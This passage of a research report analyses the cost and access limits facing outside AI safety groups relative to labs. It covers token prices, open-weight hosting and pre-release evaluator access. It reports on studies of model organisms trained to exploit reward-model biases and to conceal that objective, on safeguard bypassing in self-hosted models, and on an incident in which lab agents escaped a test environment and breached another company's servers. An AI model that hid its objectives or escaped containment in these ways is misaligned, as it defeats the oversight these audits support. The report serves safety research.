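In the first row, the lab was already near the maximum and had almost nothing left to gain. With the logarithm, multiplying the tokens by 13 adds the same value wherever a group starts. With the square root, both sides' value grows 3.6-fold, so the lab's lead does too. The lab still has ten times the group's value, so the gap has not changed if it is measured as a ratio rather than a difference.

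A group rarely knows the exact curve for its work, but it can ask which side would learn more if both doubled their tokens. If the group would learn more, a price fall narrows the gap, at least at first. If V(N) is the value of N tokens and V′(N) is its slope, a small fall in price narrows the gap when N × V′(N) is larger for the group than for the lab.

#### Looking for a known behaviour

The levelling-off curve fits the search for a specific behaviour very well. Suppose a target model does something harmful in one of every 45 scenarios. With four or five scenarios, the outside group has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. With 59, the chance is about 73%. The lab was almost certain to see it from the start. This fit follows from the laws of probability, as long as the scenarios are independent and the judge recognises the behaviour when it appears.

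The same calculation gives the opposite result for a rarer behaviour. If the behaviour appears in one scenario out of 4,500, a 13-fold price fall raises the lab's chance of seeing it from about 10% to 73%, and the group's from 0.1% to 1.3%. The lab's lead grows from 9 percentage points to 71. After two more 13-fold falls, the group's chance would reach 89% and the lead would shrink to 11 points. Cheaper tokens therefore narrow the gap for common failures but at first widen it for rare ones.

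Estimating how often a model misbehaves follows a similar pattern. If the true rate is near 50%, an outside group that samples 1,000 scenarios has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, and a lab that samples 100,000 has one of 0.3. After a 13-fold price fall, the same budgets bring the margins down to about 0.9 and 0.1. The lab's estimate is still more precise, but for most decisions the difference no longer matters. The match to this pattern is also firm, but only for random error. Extra runs can't correct a biased judge or unrealistic scenarios.

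#### Getting more out of one agent

The gains from using more tokens on a single attempt at a task also seem to level off. The METR curves that Ord used show this, and Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most of their runs. An outside group may therefore lose little by limiting each agent to a modest number of tokens. These results come from software and general agent tasks, so they are only moderately strong evidence about safety work. Newer models may also keep improving up to higher token counts.

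Before that point, a logarithm is often a better description. Gundlach and colleagues cite results in which benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of inference spending until they near the maximum. If audits follow the same pattern, a price fall improves the work of a lab and an outside group by the same amount. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score is a poor proxy for what a team learns about a model's behavior.

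#### Looking for the best new idea

When agents propose and test hundreds of methods, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best result is often the one that matters. How fast it improves with more attempts depends on how rare very good ideas are. If each further step up in quality is rarer than the last by the same factor, the best result from N attempts grows roughly with the logarithm of N, and a price fall leaves the lab's lead unchanged. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, the best result can grow with the square root of N or faster, and a price fall widens the lab's lead.

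Both matches are speculative, because they depend on a distribution of ideas that nobody knows. The scoring also matters. Wen and colleagues' agents came so close to the maximum score that a lab with far more tokens could hardly have scored higher. An open-ended search for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of has no maximum score, and it is the most plausible case for the square root. Staff and experiments can limit either kind of search before tokens do.

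#### Completing a study of fixed size

A price fall can remove the gap for work that is worth little until it is complete, such as the earlier comparison that takes 5,000 audits. A group with $10,000 might want to do as many runs as Kapoor and colleagues, who paid $40,000. If any model of similar ability will do, a 13-fold fall would bring the cost to about $3,100 within a year, and a 5-fold fall would bring it to $8,000. At Zhu's rate, the cost would still be $24,000 after one year, and the group would have to wait almost three years. If the study has to use the same nine models and their prices fall 7% a year, the group would have to wait about 19 years, long after the models had stopped being sold.

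The match is reliable for any study whose size the researchers can calculate in advance. A price fall can also open a gap, because it lets the lab do some very large studies for the first time. In the example where the lab has 100 million tokens and the group has 1 million, a 13-fold fall closes the gap for studies that need between 1 and 13 million tokens and opens one for studies that need between 100 million and 1.3 billion. For sizes in between, the lab could already do the study and the group still can't. Once a pilot has shown how many tokens its project needs, an outside group can tell fairly easily which range the project falls in.

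### When the lab has the cheaper model first

A lab can use a new model as soon as it works, while outsiders have to wait for its release, so the lab benefits from each price fall first. The comparison so far has left out this lead. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold a year and the lab is six months ahead, a dollar buys the lab about 3.6 times as much work as it buys an outsider (the square root of 13). This advantage comes on top of the lab's larger budget and lower cost per token. Nardo estimates that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months. With a three-month lead, the factor is 1.9.

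| Yearly fall in price | Three months ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4.7-fold, for a score reached two years ago | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 13-fold, on average | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 75-fold, for a newly reached score | 2.9 | 8.7 |

A head start is therefore worth most for work that only the newest models can do, though the last row probably overstates how much it is worth. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall so quickly at first partly because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. A lab never pays that premium, so it gains nothing when the premium disappears.

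A lab's advantage from any one model ends when the lab releases it. If the lab is already using a successor by then, it regains the same advantage, but the advantage doesn't build up from year to year. It grows only if labs hold models back for longer or prices fall faster.

A factor of 3.6 makes no difference in a search that levels off, such as the one for the behaviour in one scenario out of 45, if the lab was already certain to find the behaviour. If returns follow the logarithm, the factor adds about 1.3 to a lead of 4.6, and if they follow the square root, it roughly doubles the lead. In a study of fixed size, the outside group finishes up to six months later than it could have with the lab's model. That delay may hardly matter for a study of training methods, but it could make an audit useless to anyone deciding whether to release the audited model.

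### When lab budgets grow too

The calculation also assumes that both budgets stay the same. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of its bill for the third quarter of 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, which suggests that labs are using many more of their own tokens.

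If a lab spends a constant share of its budget on safety research, its safety team's budget grows as fast as the lab's. A team that could buy 100 million tokens could then buy 5.2 billion after a year in which prices fell 13-fold and the lab's budget grew 4-fold. An outside group with a fixed grant would go from 1 million tokens to 13 million, so the ratio of the team's tokens to the group's would rise from 100 to 400.

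The lab's lead would grow from 4.6 to about 6.0 with the logarithm, and from 9 to about 68 with the square root. To stop the token ratio from rising, the group would have to raise four times as much money every year, which few funders could support for long.

For the other two kinds of work, the lab's growing budget makes no difference. The group's chance of seeing the behaviour that occurs in one scenario in 45 still rises from 10% to 73%, and the group can still complete the study that needs 10 million tokens. A funder who can't match the growth of lab budgets can still pay for such work, if the group can use the models it needs.

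## What outside groups can do with open-weight models

An outside group doesn't need a developer's cooperation to use an open-weight model. Once the group has downloaded the model's parameters, also called weights, the developer can't cap its spending, slow its requests or retire the model halfway through a study. The group still needs computers to run the model, and the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. That delay matters much less when the group is using a model to do research than when it is studying the newest models.

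### What the weights make possible

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can rerun an experiment on it years later, whereas nobody can repeat an experiment on a hosted model once its developer has updated or withdrawn it. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports that no data flow back to a provider when users host a model privately. This helps with audits that start from records of real work, because the people who donate those records may not want them sent to a company.

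A group can also fine-tune the model as it likes. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. Safety researchers use it to build "model organisms", models with a deliberately implanted flaw. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether an audit finds it.

With the weights, researchers can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break activations down into features, some of which correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. Researchers also control the exact text that goes into the model, so they can write the opening of its reply or have it continue a document outside any conversation, which a hosted chat model may not allow.

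Open-weight models can also make it easier to run audits that require harmful requests, though this also helps people who want to misuse them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists hostile prompts. Even unmodified, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks on software.

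Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outside groups can therefore study what these models do, but they usually can't trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it.

### Hosting a model or buying tokens

A group can rent a server for an open-weight model or buy tokens from a company that already hosts it. Rent is the same whether the server is busy or idle, so the cost of each token depends on utilisation:

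cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ (tokens per second × 0.0036 × utilisation)

Suppose a server with eight data-centre GPUs costs $20 an hour. That is $2.50 per GPU, slightly more than the $2 DeepSeek assumed in 2025. If the server generates 5,000 tokens a second at full load, it produces 18 million an hour at $1.11 per million. The price and speed are only examples, and both vary widely, so a group would get a better estimate from a current quote and the speed it measures in a short trial.

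| How busy the server is | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always full | 100% | $1.11 |
| The rate 22V Research assumed for Anthropic | 60% | $1.85 |
| Full for a 40-hour week, idle otherwise | 24% | $4.67 |
| Full for 17 hours a week | 10% | $11.11 |

Small groups rarely get near 60%. A server reaches its top speed only when it processes many conversations at once, because it can then use the parameters for all of them each time it reads them from memory. In the example audit, each conversation produces about 2,000 output tokens a minute, so the group would need to run 150 conversations at once to fill this server. It could do that for an hour or two, but then its staff would spend days reading the transcripts. A lab or hosting company serves thousands of customers, so when one stops, another is usually active. It can also run batch jobs and training during quiet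 hours.

A group can choose between renting a server and buying tokens from the developer by comparing the cost of the whole job. CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, lists the developer's prices as $1.74 per million new input tokens, $0.0145 per million cached input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. With caching, one pass of the 1,000-scenario audit would cost about $162, which would also rent the $20-an-hour server for eight hours. At full speed, the server takes 67 minutes to write the 20 million output tokens and longer than that to read the input. Renting could therefore be cheaper if the group has everything ready and switches the server off promptly. Leaving the server on for a month costs $14,400, enough for almost 90 passes at DeepSeek's prices.

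The eight hours also have to cover loading the model and fixing mistakes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits easily on such a server. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits and may need two servers, which would halve the time to four hours. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, as the developer seems to do for its own customers. It first checked that its set-up worked by reproducing two of the developer's published scores. Any group that hosts a model can run the same check, which is useful because the effects of a wrong setting are easily mistaken for a finding about the model.

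Control over the model is a stronger reason to choose an open-weight model than price, which is seldom a good reason on its own. The same pass costs about $17 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and generating the output alone costs more than that on the $20 server. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks and found that V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more.

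Hosting companies offer only part of the control a group has when it runs an open-weight model itself. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that results from a hosted service might differ, particularly in tests of safeguards. A group that needs an open-weight model as a judge can usually buy tokens from a hosting company and pay nothing while the model is idle. The group needs its own server when it wants to read activations, modify the model it is testing or be sure which version it is testing.

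### What researchers have built on open models

The best-known model organism is a closed model that Anthropic trained in 2025 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

One team trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to prefer replies that exploited the biases, and finally to hide this objective when questioned. For the later stages they used a simpler method than Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which needs complex software that few outsiders have. The model also learned to exploit five biases that the team had left out of the second stage. After the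 final stage, automated questioning almost never got it to reveal its objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

Testing an auditing method on a single model organism gives little evidence of whether it works in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them, also based on Llama 3.3 70B. Between them, the models have 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. The team implanted each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

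An investigator agent powered by Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens and finished with ten guesses. The team ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue, written by another model | 58.0% |
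| User messages that the target itself generates, from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Openings for the target's replies, written by another model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed control over the raw text that the target model receives, which comes with the weights, but they didn't involve reading activations. Tools that used activations helped with some models. When the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation, it succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight when it could see features from a sparse autoencoder. More often, the agent ignored useful tools or misread what they showed. The ranking of tools would be good news for groups with four-figure API budgets, but it could change as agents improve.

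An outside group could afford this kind of study. Testing 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 repeats each, takes 11,648 runs, in which the investigator generates about 290 million output tokens. These would cost roughly $150 at Haiku 5.5's price, though the investigator's input tokens and the server for the targets would add considerably more.

Building the models is also cheap. The team used 40,000 documents to implant a behaviour. If each is 500 tokens, training on them once takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about six hours, for $15 at $2.50 an hour. Having a frontier model write the documents would probably cost more than the training. Their 20 million tokens would cost $500 at Claude Opus 5's list price and $10 at Haiku 5.5's.

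Anthropic's staff and models contributed to both projects, so neither clearly shows what outsiders can do alone. Five of AuditBench's 11 authors work at Anthropic. The other six came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the training programme MATS or the University of Freiburg. The example conversations came from a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet, which most outside groups can't use. Two of the Anthropic employees, Samuel Marks and Rowan Wang, also worked on the replication, and Claude wrote the replication's hostile questions. But both teams released their models and data, so other researchers can now test auditing tools on them without Anthropic's help.

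Open models have also made it easier to study emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three models, one each on medical, financial and sports material, then gave each model 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

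The same researchers measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. All the misaligned answers came from the medical model, but the other two models shifted towards them by similar amounts. For each model, nine of the ten held-out answer pairs shifted in the expected direction. This is some evidence that different narrow training leads to similar changes, though ten pairs is a very small sample. The experiment needed only 4,032 free-form replies, which at 500 tokens each would cost about $22 even on the server that is busy 10% of the time.

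### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

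Official and academic-style estimates of the lag from earlier in the year were mostly longer. For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in its May evaluation. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before.

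The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results, and warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

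Epoch AI also uses a more generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. It counts an open model as matching a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months.

Even when two models score the same, the lag between them depends on the start date. Suppose an open model released in April matches a closed model released the previous August, and no better closed model appeared until November. The open model is eight months behind counting from August, but five months behind counting from November. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 counts from the closed model's release, while Epoch AI looks for the last day before a better one appeared. Raschka's figure also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when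 Moonshot released its weights.

A group that wants an agent for unfamiliar research tasks should probably give more weight to CAISI's private tests, so it is safer to plan for a lag of six to eight months than three. But those tests are older than Raschka's comparison, and the newest open models may have narrowed the gap since.

The lag also varies by subject. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's Barry reported a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A group that studies cyber risks can't assume that a model's overall score reflects its cyber abilities.

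All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. If Nardo is right that labs' internal models are another three to six months ahead, an outside group with only open weights uses models 6 to 14 months behind the ones lab researchers use.

### Open models as research agents

For many research jobs, a model from several months ago is good enough. AuditBench used a small closed model, Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Haiku 4.5 scores 143.1 on Epoch AI's capability index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. An outside group could therefore repeat the study with a more capable open-weight model, though a higher score doesn't guarantee better questions. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, a moderately sized open judge performed nearly as well as the expensive reference model.

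Open models are also becoming usable for longer tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) rates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that either kind is adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's.

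The case is weaker for agents that have to write and run whole experiments. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On the private PortBench, they scored 42% and 78%. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. An open agent that scores nearly as well on a public benchmark may therefore need much more supervision in a new codebase.

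Closed models can refuse to grade some transcripts, as Opus 5 did for Ahlqvist and colleagues. For an audit about cyberattacks, a less capable judge that grades every transcript could be more useful than a more capable one that refuses some. When a group checks its judge against hand-labelled transcripts, it should therefore include some on subjects that closed models refuse.

### Open models as stand-ins for frontier targets

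Findings about an open-weight model hold for a frontier model only if they transfer, and the evidence on transfer is mixed in both directions.

In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether results from a lab's model carry over to an open one. In Anthropic's original audit, having the model write the user's next message revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour revealed them in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the finished Llama version. The team also described new reward-model biases in a prompt to see whether the models would exploit them. Training had clearly made the original, a Claude Haiku model, more likely to exploit a bias when the prompt attributed it to a reward model, with an increase of 11 percentage points. The difference on Llama was small and could have been due to chance.

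Other results did carry over. Both models exploited biases that their training had left out, and a sparse autoencoder picked out a feature related to the hidden objective in each. The replication changed both the model and the training method, so either change could have caused the differences. An outsider who relied on the Llama version alone would have concluded that two methods were useless, although they had worked, if rarely, on a lab's own model.

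It is hard to predict whether a new method will transfer in the other direction, from small open models to large closed ones. Wen and colleagues' method gave no clear gain on the large closed models, while Chen and colleagues' methods worked well.

AuditBench shows that findings can fail to transfer even between versions of the same model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future frontier models. They also suspect that implanted flaws are easier to find than ones that arise naturally. If so, a tool is unlikely to do better on real problems than on AuditBench,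 and even one that does well there may fail.

Waiting for an open model to catch up doesn't solve the problem, because models with similar abilities can behave very differently. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 but answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than the American models in the same test, so its refusal rate would have been a poor estimate of theirs. Ahlqvist and colleagues found similar differences among closed models when they made their audits more realistic.

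Outside groups can use an open-weight model to show that a kind of failure is possible, as the emergent misalignment studies do, because one clear case is enough. They can also use one to show that an auditing tool misses flaws it ought to find. To claim that one training method is better than another, they need evidence from several models, preferably from different developers. They can't use an open model to establish how often Claude Fable 5.2 deceives its users, because that rate is specific to Fable.

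A group studying a closed model that is on public sale can still do most of the preparation on an open one. With Haiku 5.5 as auditor and judge, a pass of the example audit costs about $65 when the target is DeepSeek V4 Pro and $510 when it is Fable 5.2. Twenty rounds of improving the scenarios would cost about $1,300 on V4 Pro and $10,200 on Fable. The group could then spend about $1,700 on the full audit of Fable, with three runs of each scenario and the usual repeats. It should also try a small sample on Fable early, because scenarios that work well on V4 Pro may not provoke the same behaviour in Fable.

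## The access that outside groups cannot buy

An outside group with enough money can study any closed model sold to the public, and it can also examine the internals of open-weight models. But some questions about the newest closed models require special access, such as to a version with its safeguards off or to a record of how the developer trained it. Developers don't sell this access. They give it to people they choose, often for a few weeks and with conditions, so cheaper tokens don't help other groups get it.

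### A $168 test that few groups could run

In November 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's newest models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. A setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended, without which the costs might have been higher.

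If the medians are typical, the 23 runs cost about $6,700, which a group with $10,000 could have paid. But the group still couldn't have done the study, because AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. A customer who spent the same $168 on the public version would mostly learn how well the safeguards hold, not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

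Tokens were also a small part of the cost. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Even one person working full time for those five months, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues' researchers earned, would cost about $120,000, or 18 times the bill for the runs. A 13-fold fall in token prices would have saved AISI around $6,000, but other groups would still not have had permission to run the test.

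### What a study may need

The table lists seven things that a study may need and that a token price doesn't include.

| What the study needs | A question that fails without it | Who gets it now |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only version, or one with safeguards off | What can the model do for someone who gets past its refusals? | Lab staff, and evaluators such as AISI and METR for some tests |
| An unreleased model | Is the model safe to release, or to use inside the company? | Lab staff, and a few evaluators shortly before release |
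| Weights and activations | Does the model represent something internally that its replies don't show? | Anyone, for open-weight models; almost only lab staff, for closed ones |
| Full reasoning text | Did the model plan the behaviour, or notice that it was in a test? | Lab staff, and METR in at least one investigation |
| Training data and checkpoints | Which data caused the behaviour, and when did it first appear? | Lab staff; evaluators sometimes get late checkpoints |
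| Usage records | How often does the behaviour occur in real use? | Lab staff; outsiders mostly rely on volunteers |
| Permission under the terms of service | Can the group provoke harmful behaviour without losing its account? | Customers whose work the developer has approved |

Developers train models to refuse some requests and also put separate filters around them. They can switch off the filters without retraining the model, so a model with its safeguards off may still refuse requests that a helpful-only model would answer. An outsider whose request is blocked often can't tell whether the model's training or a filter blocked it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why auditors need more than the ability to send queries. A group that asks a developer for "the model without safeguards" should specify which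 safeguards it means.

Reasoning text matters most when an agent does something harmful over many steps, because what it wrote before each action may show whether it had considered the harm. OpenAI monitors this text for GPT-6 Astra, but outside customers often see only a summary. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute because, as Casper and colleagues note, the justifications language models give tend not to match how they reached a decision. The reasoning text is better evidence, though it can also be misleading.

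To find out where a behaviour came from, a researcher needs the training data or a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the training data and methods among the things the company did not disclose. Developers of open-weight models rarely disclose their training data either.

Usage records show how often a model misbehaves with real users, which no number of invented scenarios can show. An audit measures how often it misbehaves in situations the auditor thought of, and real users may rarely create those situations. Ahlqvist and colleagues had about 3,000 donated sessions to compare with their audits. If a failure occurs in one real session out of 10,000, a sample of that size has only a 26% chance of containing at least one case, while a lab with millions of sessions would have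 hundreds of cases.

A group can have money and a working account but still lack permission to test a model, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which tells security researchers how to report flaws, appears to exclude red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models from its scope, though it invites people to report jailbreaks and other safety problems by email. A group planning to send thousands of harmful requests should therefore get written approval first, or it may lose its account partway through.

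### One model under two names

Anthropic restricts who can use one version of its most capable model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

For many studies, the choice between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 hardly matters. On a benchmark of scientific work by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such differences to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A group that studies flattery or deception would probably lose little by using Fable. A group that studies cyberattacks can't assume the same, and Anthropic gives only Mythos's scores on its two cybersecurity benchmarks.

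Biomedical researchers apply for Mythos through a life sciences programme. Security researchers use Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Two weeks, currently longer |
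| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher can apply only for Defense Access and must show government photo identification. Every tier of the programme includes Mythos, but the model's page mentions only vetted organisations, so an individual should confirm which models an approval covers before planning a study. Universities and nonprofits can apply as organisations. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of security-testing experience, which a small group of alignment researchers may well lack.

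The programme suits people who use Claude for security work better than people who study Claude. By default, approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent searches for software flaws. An audit of how Mythos behaves doesn't clearly fit either category. Approved users may still see some refusals, so even an approved group might not be able to measure Mythos as cleanly as AISI measured GPT-6.2 Astra.

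Access to Mythos is also less dependable than an ordinary API account. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations once the US government approved. A study that takes months, particularly one outside the United States, needs a second target model in case it loses access. Anthropic also keeps prompts and replies for 30 days by default, which may rule out audits based on confidential records.

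### What evaluators get, and on what terms

Evaluators with early access often have very little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that companies and evaluators have published. METR had three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These were different kinds of evaluation, so the dates don't prove that evaluators are getting less time.

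Automation is especially useful when testing time is short. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and 12 runs of about 15 hours each would have taken more than a week one after another. A team that runs them in parallel can finish in days. Cheaper and faster inference therefore helps evaluators who already have access, and may widen the gap between them and outside groups that have none.

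The terms on publication vary as well. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asks people not to call those projects audits, partly for that reason. METR could publish its GPT-5 evaluation, but only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved it. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. Readers can't know what a company would have refused to approve, so a favourable report is weaker evidence if it needed the company's approval.

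METR has since gained broader access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all provided access for the study. The most detailed access came after an accident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, who published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in late August.

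The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. In the full report, METR (2026) explains that OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had constructed the datasets and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* counts about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Redwood Research says OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high rate limits, which let them analyse this material quickly.

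OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so no outside group could have bought access to it. Even the investigators could apparently study only its transcripts and not run it, which makes it hard to test what caused the behaviour.

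An evaluator also depends on employees who can explain what the data mean. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

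OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI punished ordinary cooperation with an evaluator or a real breach of confidence. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell METR, which would find it hard to detect what they left out.

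### Whether deeper access finds more

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. The experiment used the Anthropic model that Sheshadri and colleagues later rebuilt on Llama. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth had only API access and no training data, and failed.

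The result fits the view that deeper access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. If two more API teams had competed and also failed, the chance of all three failures falling on API teams would have been one in 20. The teams also had different members, and one skilled or lucky person can decide a contest like this.

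Even if access did make the difference, the experiment can't show which kind of access mattered. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The data may have been unusually helpful, because the developers had implanted the flaw partly by training the model on documents that described it. Training data probably wouldn't describe a flaw that arose by accident.

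AuditBench provides far more runs, though with an AI investigator instead of human teams. Controlling the raw text the target receives helped the investigator most, while altering the target's activations made the investigator less successful. A group negotiating with a lab might therefore gain more from permission to write the opening of a model's replies than from access to its activations, and the lab would be giving away much less.

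Casper and colleagues argue generally for deeper access. They define black-box access as the ability to send queries and read replies. White-box access adds the weights and activations and the ability to fine-tune. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, code and internal test results.

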